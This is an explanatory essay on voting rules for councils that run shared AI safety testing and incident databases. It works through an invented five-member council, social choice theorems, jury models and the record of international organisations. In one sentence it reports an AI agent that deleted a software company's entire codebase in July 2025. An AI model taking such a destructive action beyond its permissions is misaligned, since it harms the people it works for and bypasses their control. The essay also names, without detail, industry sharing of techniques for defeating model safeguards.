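# Decision rules for shared AI safety testing and incident databases

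## What is shared, who shares it, and what a decision rule does

A decision rule specifies whose agreement, and how much of it, a group needs to adopt a proposal. AI safety needs such rules because AI companies, governments, university researchers and civil-society groups have begun to build resources that they cannot run well separately. These are facilities for testing AI models, databases of AI incidents, and pools of computing power. Someone has to decide which tests count, what to publish and who gets to use the computing power. The parties are unequal in nearly every important respect, and some are commercial rivals.

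### The shared resources

Testing infrastructure includes test sets, secure environments in which to run them, staff who know how to run them, and access to the models. Much current testing concerns agents, AI systems that work through a task over many steps by reading files, running commands and trying again when something fails. Testing them is expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to test agents, puts a single pass of one software-engineering benchmark (a standard test set) at over $2,200 for the most expensive of three leading models. Thirty passes would cost over $66,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running another well-known benchmark had stayed roughly constant, but the newer, longer tests were already too expensive for independent and academic testers. These sums are minor for a frontier developer, a company that builds the most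 capable AI models, but they can determine whether a university group runs a test at all. Saving money is therefore a reason to share mostly for the poorer members.

Everyone benefits from comparable test results. Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and get different scores because they used different model settings or marked the answers differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, finished its first guidance on such matters in 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Network members have also run three joint testing exercises, and AISI describes the third as an exercise on agents.

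Yet developers and testers each have something to hide from the other. A developer does not want outsiders to see its model's parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief could copy them. A tester does not want the developer to see the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society, describes an ideal facility in which the tester cannot directly reach the parameters and the developer cannot find out exactly which tests were run. According to the agenda, such facilities are feasible, but practice lags well behind. Some test material is also dangerous. Canada's institute, in a contribution that AISI summarises, argues that testers should be open about their methods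 but withhold data sets such as those on chemical and biological weapons.

An incident database records AI failures and, if its keepers choose, near misses, which are events that could have done harm but did not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a July 2025 case in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. If a permission check had stopped the deletion, the same error would have been a near miss, and nearly as instructive. Aviation is the model for pooling such records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that without a common record, every product team starts from zero and companies keep repeating one another's mistakes. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, gives a more self-interested reason in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*: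 where nobody keeps good statistics, the public blames even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

But legal liability discourages companies from sharing. A court can make a company hand over an honest account of how its product hurt someone, and a plaintiff's lawyer can use that account against it. McGregor points to March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, adds fears of regulatory penalties and of losing ground to competitors, and warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants have these fears. McGregor wants more reports but describes the liability problem in much the same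 way, which is a reason not to dismiss the brief as industry self-interest.

Unlike test results and incident records, computing power ("compute") is in limited supply, so an hour of processor time that one team uses is unavailable to others. A developer that lends its processors for safety work cannot use them for its own products in the meantime. Pooling processors is still useful because outside researchers would otherwise have too few to test large models properly.

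Economists call a good rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others out. A public good is neither. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues class compute, research funding and specialised talent as both rivalrous and excludable, while the safety knowledge they produce often has the character of a public good. Companies left to themselves will probably produce too little of this knowledge, because a developer that pays for a safety test bears the whole cost while everyone benefits, including competitors who paid nothing. Each developer therefore has some reason to wait for the others. This likely shortfall is the basic economic case for a joint body with a budget.

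A test set differs from a public good such as clean air because its keeper can withhold it, and because each disclosure makes it a little less useful, since developers may train on what they have seen. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "club good" for something that many can use at once but that its owners can close to outsiders. An incident exchange open only to its members fits that description well. A council that manages a club good will argue about who gets access, as well as about who pays, which is the usual dispute over a public good.

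### What a council decides, and who sits on it

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest", often even between competitors, at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. This seems right as far as it goes. But parties can agree that a test should exist and disagree about nearly everything in it. A council that runs shared resources has at least these decisions to take:

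- whether to admit a new member, which dilutes the vote of every existing one;
- whether to adopt a test, and so which dangers to look for;
- where to set the pass mark, the score that separates an acceptable result from an unacceptable one;
- whether to publish a finding, and whether to name the developer;
- how to classify an incident: as a serious failure, a near miss or nothing much;
- how to spend money;
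- how to allocate compute among teams that all want it;
- whether to change its own rules, including the rule for changing them.

The example council is an invented body with five members. Two frontier developers, A and B, pay 40 and 30 per cent of its budget. A government institute, G, pays 15 per cent, a university evaluator, U, pays 10, and a civil-society group, C, pays 5. If the council weights votes by funding, each member gets one vote for each percentage point it pays, for a total of 100 votes.

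Money is the easiest inequality to measure, which is one reason founders so often base votes on it. Members with more money also tend to have more compute. A and B own large stocks of processors, and C may own none. Technical expertise, which here means knowing how to build a test and read its result, is only loosely related to money, and U may well know more about testing than most of B's staff. Still, Knight, the head of an American foundation, argues in the opinion piece *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that a small number of frontier companies control the talent and the means of evaluation as well as the computing resources, and that governments end up relying on information from the firms they are trying to govern.

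Access to a model depends on whose model it is. A can examine its own model as closely as it likes, but B's hardly at all. U, however expert, sees only what A and B let it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers give outsiders access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely learns, and that they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

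People also differ in their exposure to harm if a dangerous model passes. Brundage and colleagues write that people outside the companies feel most of the effects of these systems and have little ability to scrutinise or contest them. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 meeting on AI governance made the same complaint about whole societies, and called for lasting shared systems of testing and reporting. In the example council, C may be the only member representing the people with most to lose, and it has 5 of the 100 votes. Weighting votes by funding reflects differences in funding but ignores differences in expertise, access and exposure. Equal votes ignore all four, so they are not obviously better.

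### Rules and defaults

Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if every member votes for it. Under consensus, it passes if no member formally objects, so a member with doubts can stay silent without blocking it. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, and a supermajority is a stated share above half, such as two thirds. Each member may have one vote, or the council can use weighted voting, which gives members different numbers of votes according to a criterion such as funding or use. The quota is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass.

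A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts at once. In the Council of the European Union, ordinary measures need the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, and those states must represent 65 per cent of the EU's population. These figures come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note that draws a good deal on conversations with language models. A council can also group members with similar interests into chambers, each of which must agree to a proposal separately. The example council might put A and B in one chamber and G, U and C in another.

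A veto is the power of one member to stop a proposal alone. Under unanimity, every member has one. Weighted voting can create one even if the charter doesn't mention it. If the quota is above 60, A has a veto because the other four members hold only 60 votes between them. The United States has an effective veto of this kind over amendments at the International Monetary Fund, where, as Forethought notes, the quota is 85 per cent. This is one reason a member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its voting power, which is how often its vote changes the result.

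Finally, the members can hand a decision to an independent board, whose members sit as individuals and not as delegates. The council then votes only on who sits on the board and what its instructions are. A council can also mix these arrangements, requiring unanimity for one kind of decision and using a simple majority or a board for another.

A single vote shows how much depends on the choice of decision rule. Suppose the proposal is to adopt a test that A's engineers wrote. A and B vote for it, and G, U and C vote against it.

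| Rule | Votes for | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting, simple majority | 70 of 100 | more than 50 | passes |
| Weighted voting, two-thirds supermajority | 70 of 100 | 67 | passes |
| One member, one vote, simple majority | 2 of 5 | 3 | fails |
| Double majority (members and weighted votes) | 2 of 5, and 70 of 100 | 3, and more than 50 | fails |
| Two chambers, a majority in each | 2 of 2, and 0 of 3 | 2, and 2 | fails |
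| Unanimity | 2 of 5 | 5 | fails |

Each member's view is the same in every row. Under consensus, a single formal objection from G, U or C would stop the test, but all three might prefer to stay silent rather than argue with the members who pay 70 per cent of the bills.

A decision rule consists of a threshold and a default, which is what happens if the council reaches no decision, and both matter. Forethought, following the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, describes the usual trade-off, which concerns only the threshold. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and harder to reach, but it also lets a majority override fewer members against their interests.

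Suppose the council has tested A's newest model and the result is bad. Under one charter, a finding stays private unless all five members vote to publish it. A votes no, so the finding stays private. Under another charter, every finding becomes public after 60 days unless all five vote to withhold it. A now needs the votes of B, G, U and C to keep the finding private, and C alone can ensure it becomes public by voting no. Both charters require unanimity, but the first lets any one member block publication and the second lets any one member guarantee it.

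Majority rules have this problem too. Suppose A recuses itself, meaning it does not vote on its own model, and the council decides by weighted majority of the remaining 60 votes. B has 30 of them, and G, U and C together have the other 30. If B opposes publication and the others favour it, neither side has more than half, so the default applies.

A default can also be more than a plain yes or no. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, at first required important proposals to have the votes of the United States plus a further 12.5 per cent, which meant at least some European support. After 60 days, Forethought reports, the further share fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could reach without any Europeans, so European members could delay a measure for two months but could not block it by themselves. A charter for shared AI testing could similarly lower its threshold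 after a set period, pass a stalled question to a board, or let an old test lapse unless the council renews it. These defaults change who gains from delay, and in a council where some members would be happy for nothing to happen, that may matter more than whether the quota is 51 or 67.

The AI bodies that face these choices, or soon will, are still few and new. The International Network brings together ten members, including Kenya and the European Union, to work on the science of testing. The Frontier Model Forum has piloted sharing safety information among six large developers. The AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded, publicly catalogues harms. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies hope to launch this self-regulator by early 2027.

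## The case for unanimity and consensus

A developer that joins a shared testing body risks losing control of information that it cannot take back. Suppose the example council decides by simple majority, with one vote per member. B, G, U and C could vote to make A hand over the details of an unreleased model, and A would have to comply or leave. This worry is plausible because B is A's competitor. Under unanimity, A could block the demand by voting no, and if nothing happens when members disagree, the most A could lose is its fees.

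Unanimity gives poor members the same protection. C holds 5 of the 100 weighted votes, so A and B can ignore it under weighted majority but not under unanimity. No member therefore has to trust the others to behave well when decisions must be unanimous.

Unanimity matters most when a body needs a particular member who expects to lose votes. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries producing aluminium ore. The other founders accepted unanimity to get Australia to join, as Blake and Payton (2015) recount in *Balancing design objectives*, a study of voting rules in intergovernmental organisations.

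An AI safety body needs willing members even more, because only they have much of the information it needs. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, warn that companies might be less willing to let a government institute test their models if they knew the results would go to other institutes. The institutes might also withhold details of a model's architecture from one another. A majority can order a member to disclose something, but it can't easily check that the member has disclosed everything, so a member that loses the vote may share very little.

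Members are also more likely to carry out decisions they agreed to. Blake and Payton argue that unanimous decisions are largely self-enforcing, since a state that meant to break a rule would have vetoed it. That is attractive for a council with no court or police. The argument weakens over time, however, because interests change and any member that still likes an old decision can veto its repeal. Blake and Payton expect this to be uncommon, partly because many decisions expire or come up for renewal. A council that adopts AI tests by unanimity would therefore do well to give every test an expiry date.

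### Protection against delay

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modelled the price of this protection in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a member chooses a decision rule for a whole class of future decisions. The rule is a number K: how many of the N members must agree before the group acts. Two costs depend on K:

- E(K), the external costs, are the losses the member expects from decisions that others take against its interests. They fall as K rises and reach zero when K = N, because the member will not consent to its own loss.
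- D(K), the decision costs, are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They climb as K rises, and climb steeply near N.

The member picks the K that minimizes E(K) + D(K). Without decision costs, it would always pick unanimity. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock call these costs the only rational economic justification for requiring less than unanimity.

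The answer depends on the subject of the decision. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the costs, in arbitrary units, that A might expect from two kinds of decision: setting the timetable for routine tests, and ordering members to disclose details of unreleased models.

| K | D(K) | E(K), timetable | Total, timetable | E(K), disclosure | Total, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
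| 1 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 90 | 92 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 75 | 78 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 50 | 56 |
| 5 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

A prefers a simple majority of three for the timetable and, by a wide margin, unanimity for disclosure. If handling either matter alone would cost A 20 units, it would accept any of the five rules for the timetable but would refuse to join a body in which four members could order disclosure.

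Buchanan and Tullock argue, in discussing property rights, that a person whom a collective decision could severely damage may reasonably prefer no collective decision at all unless the rule comes close to unanimity. Their example is a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot and may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. Collective decisions about a developer's secrets could do similar damage. This is probably the best argument for unanimity in AI safety, but it applies only to decisions that could badly hurt a member, which excludes matters such as setting a timetable.

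D(K) climbs steeply because of holdout, which means withholding consent to extract a better deal. Suppose all five members want a new test for help with biological weapons, but B refuses to vote for it until the council gives B priority on the shared processors. If three votes were enough, the others would go ahead without B. Under unanimity they can't replace B's vote, and once B has won its concession, U may try the same thing. The test could fail even though every member prefers it to no test. Buchanan and Tullock expected the rewards of such bargaining to go to the stubborn, and thought that agreement in a group of any size would be almost impossible. They allowed that small groups might manage it with a bearable amount of time and effort, and this council has only five members.

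Laboratory evidence is more favourable to unanimity than their theory is. Agranov and Tergiman (2018) studied committees that had to agree unanimously on an allocation. When members could talk to one another, the inefficiencies seen without communication disappeared and allocations moved towards equal shares. In earlier experiments with majority voting, communication instead gave the proposer more power, because the other members competed for a place in the winning coalition. The unanimity result is a good reason to doubt that holdouts must wreck a small council. But a council setting a pass mark or deciding whether to publish a finding has no compromise as obvious as dividing a sum of money equally.

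A more serious difficulty is that E(K) reaches zero only for members. Suppose A's model is dangerous and A vetoes a warning. No member has been outvoted, but the model's users, who have no seat, bear the risk. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock do count a failure to act jointly as a cost, because it leaves an external cost in place, but they calculate costs for an individual inside the group. Giving C a seat helps only partly, because C can veto a bad decision but can't use its veto to get the warning published.

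### Judging whether a model is safe

Members can also disagree because the evidence is unclear. Suppose the example council must judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Each member judges independently, is right 70 per cent of the time, and votes accordingly.

If all five council members must vote for release, a dangerous model passes only when all five are wrong. The probability of that is 0.3 to the fifth power, or 0.24 per cent. But a safe model passes only when all five are right, which happens 16.8 per cent of the time, so the council blocks about five safe models in six.

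If all five must instead agree to block a model, the council blocks a dangerous model only 16.8 per cent of the time and lets it through the other 83.2 per cent. Unanimity therefore makes a council cautious only if the default is no release. Developers who like unanimity because it protects them may like it much less with that default.

These figures assume that members vote according to their own judgment. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied strategic voting by jurors and concluded that requiring a unanimous verdict can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant may even increase with jury size.

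The same reasoning applies to the council, with "release" in place of "convict". Suppose U's test suggests that the model is dangerous. U's vote changes the result only if the other four members have all voted for release. If they voted according to their own judgment, their votes are four signs of safety against U's one sign of danger. If the odds were even before the tests, the chance that the model is safe is then about 93 per cent. U may sensibly conclude that its own test was wrong and vote for release.

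But every other member can reason the same way, which makes votes for release less informative. Voting settles into an equilibrium, where no member can gain by changing strategy alone. If releasing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one are equally bad, a member whose test shows danger votes for release about 58 per cent of the time. A dangerous model now passes 17.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent under a simple majority, which would also release far more safe models.

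This result depends on how members weigh the two errors. The table repeats the calculation for members who think releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one.

| Votes needed to release | Relative cost of releasing a dangerous model | Dangerous model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | equal | 17.8% | 51.2% |
| 3 of 5 | equal | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| 5 of 5 | nine times | 0.4% | 18.6% |
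| 4 of 5 | nine times | 3.1% | 52.8% |
| 3 of 5 | nine times | 1.0% | 10.1% |

With these more fearful members, unanimity beats a simple majority on both counts. They have less reason to discount a bad test result under unanimity. Under a simple majority, they often vote against release even when their own test looks good, because they know that three votes are weak evidence of safety. The best of the three rules is four votes out of five, which releases dangerous models more often than unanimity does but also releases nearly three times as many safe ones. For a small council that fears a catastrophe much more than a delay, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument therefore supports a threshold slightly below unanimity, not necessarily a simple majority.

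The model also assumes that members share the same aims, hold private evidence, vote once and do not talk beforehand. A real council would break these assumptions. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends such models to include discussion and mistrials. If members with the same aims can compare their test results first, they can all vote for whatever the combined evidence supports, and the formal threshold hardly matters. In the case above where both kinds of error are equally bad, a unanimous council would then make exactly as few errors as one that decides by majority.

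Experiments support part of each side. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, had groups of three or six people decide by majority or unanimity, and let some groups deliberate first. Under unanimity, many subjects voted to convict when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which the theory does not predict. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity in groups with common and with conflicting interests. The rules produced clearly different results without discussion, but discussion greatly reduced these differences and made decisions more efficient under every rule.

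Unanimity may also lead members to look at more evidence. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that can vote now or keep gathering information. Rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while simple majority is more vulnerable to impatient members. On a testing council, these would presumably be developers with a launch date. Feddersen was more sceptical. He told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. Discussion also helps less when members shade the truth. Some of Goeree and Yariv's subjects had conflicting interests, but a developer with a product awaiting approval may have a stronger incentive to do this.

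Consensus is looser than unanimity here because silence counts as assent. Suppose release needs consensus, and a member who sees danger objects only half the time, perhaps because it doesn't want to quarrel with A. A dangerous model then passes 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.24 per cent if every member who sees danger objects. A safe model passes 44.4 per cent of the time. Whether consensus protects the public depends heavily on whether U and C can object without serious consequences for themselves, and a veto in the charter doesn't reduce those consequences.

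### The record of international organisations

Forethought notes that early international organisations used unanimity because governments believed that nobody could bind a sovereign state against its will. In the nineteenth century, technical unions began to use majority voting instead. Their authority was narrow, and the experts who staffed them accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did.

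Blake and Payton's dataset, the broadest evidence on which decision rules founders have chosen, covers 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. It records the rule that each founding charter set for ordinary decisions in the organisation's highest body. Of these charters, 44 per cent chose majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity or consensus, and 18 per cent weighted voting.

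Blake and Payton estimate that an organisation with no major power among its founders and no security or economic role had about a 50 per cent chance of adopting unanimity with five founders, 25 per cent with fifteen and almost zero with more than forty. A focus on security raised the probability by 48 percentage points. A five-member council that handles dangerous capabilities therefore looks like the kind of body whose founders often chose unanimity. These figures show which rules governments were willing to accept, but not whether the organisations then worked well.

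Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, followed 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. They measured performance as growth in the number of decisions each organisation took, and scored how far states had given up their vetoes. Over the long run, organisations with more majority voting increased their output faster. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of the veto score was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the performance index. By comparison, the European Union's index rose by 0.04, or about 120 extra decisions, from 2010 to 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty widened majority voting.

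A count of decisions doesn't measure their value, since a testing council that adopts 120 poor tests has not done better than one that adopts 10 good ones. Organisations have increasingly let in outsiders such as campaign groups, companies and scientific experts. Sommerer and colleagues also found that a large increase in this access was associated with a rise of 0.24 in the long-run index where majority voting was most common, and a fall of 0.17 where it was least common. Outside access seems to help a body that can outvote its members and to slow one that can't. In a mixed council like the example, U and C would have vetoes as well as access, which could make the slowing worse.

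A survey of people who work at the organisations points the same way (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022). According to Forethought, respondents saw organisations with consensus rules as less effective at solving problems, and rated those with deliberative practices higher on both problem-solving and legitimacy. These are perceptions, and governments may insist on consensus where the problems are hardest, so the survey cannot establish that consensus rules made organisations less effective. But it suggests that the benefits of discussion can be separated from those of a veto. A council could require its members to discuss a decision at length and then decide by majority vote.

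Many bodies that say they work by consensus can fall back on a vote. Payton argues that states bargain in "the shadow of the vote". At the International Monetary Fund, consensus usually means that directors with enough weighted votes to pass a proposal already support it, so opponents see little point in forcing a count. If the example council seeks consensus but falls back on weighted majority, G, U and C know that A and B can win with 70 votes. They may therefore agree to proposals they oppose, and the minutes will not record their opposition.

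Without such a fallback, a single objection can stop urgent work. NATO decides by consensus, and Blake and Payton describe how Turkey blocked its operational planning during the Libyan campaign in March 2011. France wanted to keep political control of the campaign outside NATO and Turkey wanted it inside, so from Turkey's perspective the veto worked as intended.

### AI bodies that work by agreement

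The Frontier Model Forum is the closest AI equivalent to a group of competitors that share confidential information by consent. Its member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director. The Forum's public description of its governance does not give the board's voting rule, so outsiders can't tell whether one firm could block a decision.

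The Forum's main achievement nevertheless came through unanimous consent. In March 2025 every member firm signed an information-sharing agreement, after about a year of work on its scope and legal protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information covered: weaknesses in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Only member firms receive the information, and each still decides what, if anything, to share.

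The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the firms had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of techniques for defeating safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work. This supports the claim that competitors will share sensitive material on terms they accept, but how strongly is hard to judge because the update does not give the number of reports or say what any firm held back.

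The arrangement has also stayed narrow. The Forum's 2023 mandate was to set up channels among companies, governments and other interested parties. About two and a half years later, its first planned step beyond its members was a pilot with other frontier developers. Channels to governments would follow "as needed". Narrow membership may make the firms comfortable enough to share, but it leaves out bodies like G, U and C.

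The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members adopted AI principles in 2019, is the clearest example of an intergovernmental body with a role in AI that formally requires all members to agree. Article 6 of its founding convention requires the mutual agreement of all members for decisions and recommendations, unless they unanimously agree otherwise for special cases. A member may abstain, in which case the decision applies only to the others, so a reluctant government need not block the rest. The example council could use this rule for a new test. If B abstained, the other four could run the test on their own models or on models they can access. The rule would not help with a finding about B's model, where B's participation is essential.

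The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes, has been less formal. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Shortly before its first meeting that November, Adan and colleagues observed that it had no formal procedures for making decisions or deciding who could join, and described it as more a gathering of separate bodies than a body itself. They proposed that countries with established institutes have votes, countries with newer efforts join working groups without a vote, and companies take part only as observers. The network does not appear to have published a voting rule since.

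It has still produced joint guidance and three testing exercises. An institute that dislikes an exercise can presumably sit it out, so agreement on this kind of work is fairly easy to reach. Agreeing to publish a bad result about a model from one member's leading developer would be much harder, and without a decision rule, the members would have to settle how to decide during the dispute.

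## The case for one member, one vote

A council that gives every member one vote and decides by simple majority can settle a dispute over a bad result by counting votes. Suppose the example council has tested A's newest model, found an alarming result, and must decide whether to publish it. G, U and C vote to publish and A and B vote against, so the result is published. If votes were weighted by funding, A and B would have won by 70 to 30, and if unanimity were required, A could have blocked publication alone. The findings that most need publishing are often ones that a powerful member would like to hide, so the majority's ability to overrule such a member is probably the best practical argument for equal votes in a safety body.

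Majority rule is also quick. Five members can vote yes or no in 32 combinations. A proposal passes in 16 of them under a simple majority, in six if it needs four votes, and in one under unanimity. A member also gains less by holding out under majority rule, because the others can usually find a third vote elsewhere.

The founders can also adopt equal votes without first agreeing on the ideal weighting, which may not be equal. Votes could be weighted by money, expertise, access to models or exposure to harm, but each would produce a different distribution, and there is no agreed way to convert one into another. Equal votes also give A and B a reason to listen to the other members, since together they still need the vote of G, U or C.

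### Two theorems about fair procedure

In 1952 Kenneth May asked which rules for choosing between two options meet four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if members swap votes with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every member reverses its vote, the result reverses too.
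- Positive responsiveness: if some members switch to an option and nobody else changes, the result never moves away from that option, and a tie breaks in its favour.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Weighted voting violates anonymity, since the result can change if A and C swap votes. A rule that requires four votes to publish a finding, and otherwise keeps it private, violates neutrality.

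The theorem supports majority rule only to the extent that a council should want all four conditions. Neutrality looks doubtful for safety decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a presumption in favour of one option, such as a defendant's innocence, can justify dropping neutrality, and a council might reasonably presume that a model is dangerous until most members are persuaded otherwise. A member that pays 40 per cent of the budget won't find anonymity self-evident either. The theorem is useful for identifying what each alternative gives up, but it can't show that giving it up is a mistake.

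May's result also covers only two options. Suppose the council can publish A's result in full, publish a summary, or wait for a second test. G and C prefer full publication, then a summary, then waiting. A and B prefer a summary, then waiting, then full publication. U prefers waiting, then full publication, then a summary, which nobody could check. Full publication beats a summary by three votes to two, a summary beats waiting by four to one, and waiting beats full publication by three to two. Nicolas de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form a cycle like this. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the chair can produce any of the three results by choosing which pair goes first. A charter with equal votes therefore needs a rule for questions with more than two options.

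The political scientist Douglas Rae considered majority rule from the viewpoint of a member who does not yet know what the council will vote on. Such a member might want the rule that least often puts it on the losing side. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that if future preferences are unknown and members vote independently, simple majority is the only threshold that minimises a member's chance of supporting a motion that fails or opposing one that passes.

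In the example council, suppose each member is equally likely to vote for or against any motion. Under a simple majority, a member's vote then matches the result 68.8 per cent of the time. If a motion needs four votes, the figure falls to 62.5 per cent, and under unanimity it falls to 53.1 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Unanimity does poorly because members who vote for a motion usually see it fail.

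Both assumptions can fail. If A and B always voted against G, U and C, A would lose every vote, however well the rule served the average member. Rae and Taylor also weight every disappointment equally, so losing a vote on the meeting timetable counts as much as losing one on disclosing a model's parameters. Their result is a good reason to use majority rule for a long run of ordinary decisions on which alliances shift, but a much weaker reason to use it for the kind of decision that a member already knows could ruin it.

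### Reaching the right answer

Condorcet gave majority rule another defence, which applies to questions that have a right answer, such as whether a model is dangerous. His jury theorem assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the members' judgments are independent once the truth is fixed. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

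Suppose each of the five council members is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five members are:

- All five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8 per cent.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 36.0 per cent.
- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9 per cent.

The total is 83.7 per cent, so pooling their votes cuts the members' error rate from 30 per cent to about 16. Nine equally good members would be right 90.1 per cent of the time. The theorem also implies that pooling votes reduces accuracy when each member is usually wrong. If each of the five were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right just 31.7 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the members are equally accurate, which U's specialists might dispute.

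Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in AI testing. Suppose G and C have no testers of their own and follow U. U's opinion then carries three of the five votes, so the council is right 70 per cent of the time, as often as U. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) connects this kind of deference to an opinion leader with the standard statistical measures of correlation.

Relying on the same evidence has a similar effect. Suppose all five members use data that A supplies about its own model. The data are sound 80 per cent of the time, and each member then reads them correctly with probability 87.5 per cent. The other 20 per cent of the time, the data are flawed and every member is wrong. Each member is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority is now right only 78.7 per cent of the time, and adding members could not raise that above 80 per cent.

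Shared data weaken a unanimity rule even more. A dangerous model gets all five votes for release whenever the shared data are misleading, which is 20 per cent of the time, but it gets them only 0.24 per cent of the time when members judge independently. When both the model under test and the data are A's, the error may be deliberate.

Panels of AI models show how strong such correlation can be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main data set the panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

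Kohli converted this to a number of votes with a standard formula, in which k judges whose errors have an average correlation r are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges with the same correlation would be worth just under two. The human annotators' errors were less correlated.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of questions the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model had the right answer.

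Council members are organisations with their own staff, and they may differ from one another more than AI models do. But testers increasingly use models to mark answers, and five organisations that use similar automated markers could share those markers' mistakes. Much of the reason for sharing a facility is that a common test lets members compare results, but a flaw in that test misleads them all. A council that counts votes as independent evidence should probably pay for at least one test that a different team designs and runs on data from another source.

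### Supermajorities as a compromise

A simple majority rule treats releasing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one as equally bad. Few people on a safety council would agree, and a higher voting threshold lets them give the two errors different weights.

Suppose again that members judge independently, are right 70 per cent of the time and vote honestly, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the council votes three to two for release, the odds that the model is safe are about 2.3 to 1. At four to one they are 12.7 to 1, and at five to nil about 69 to 1. The council should release the model only if those odds exceed the ratio of the harm from releasing a dangerous model to the harm from blocking a safe one. It should therefore require three votes if that ratio is below 2.3, four if it is between 2.3 and 12.7, and five if it is between 12.7 and 69.

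| Votes needed | A member's vote matches the result | Dangerous model passes | Safe model passes | Members needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 68.8% | 16.3% | 83.7% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 62.5% | 3.1% | 52.8% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 16.8% | 1 |

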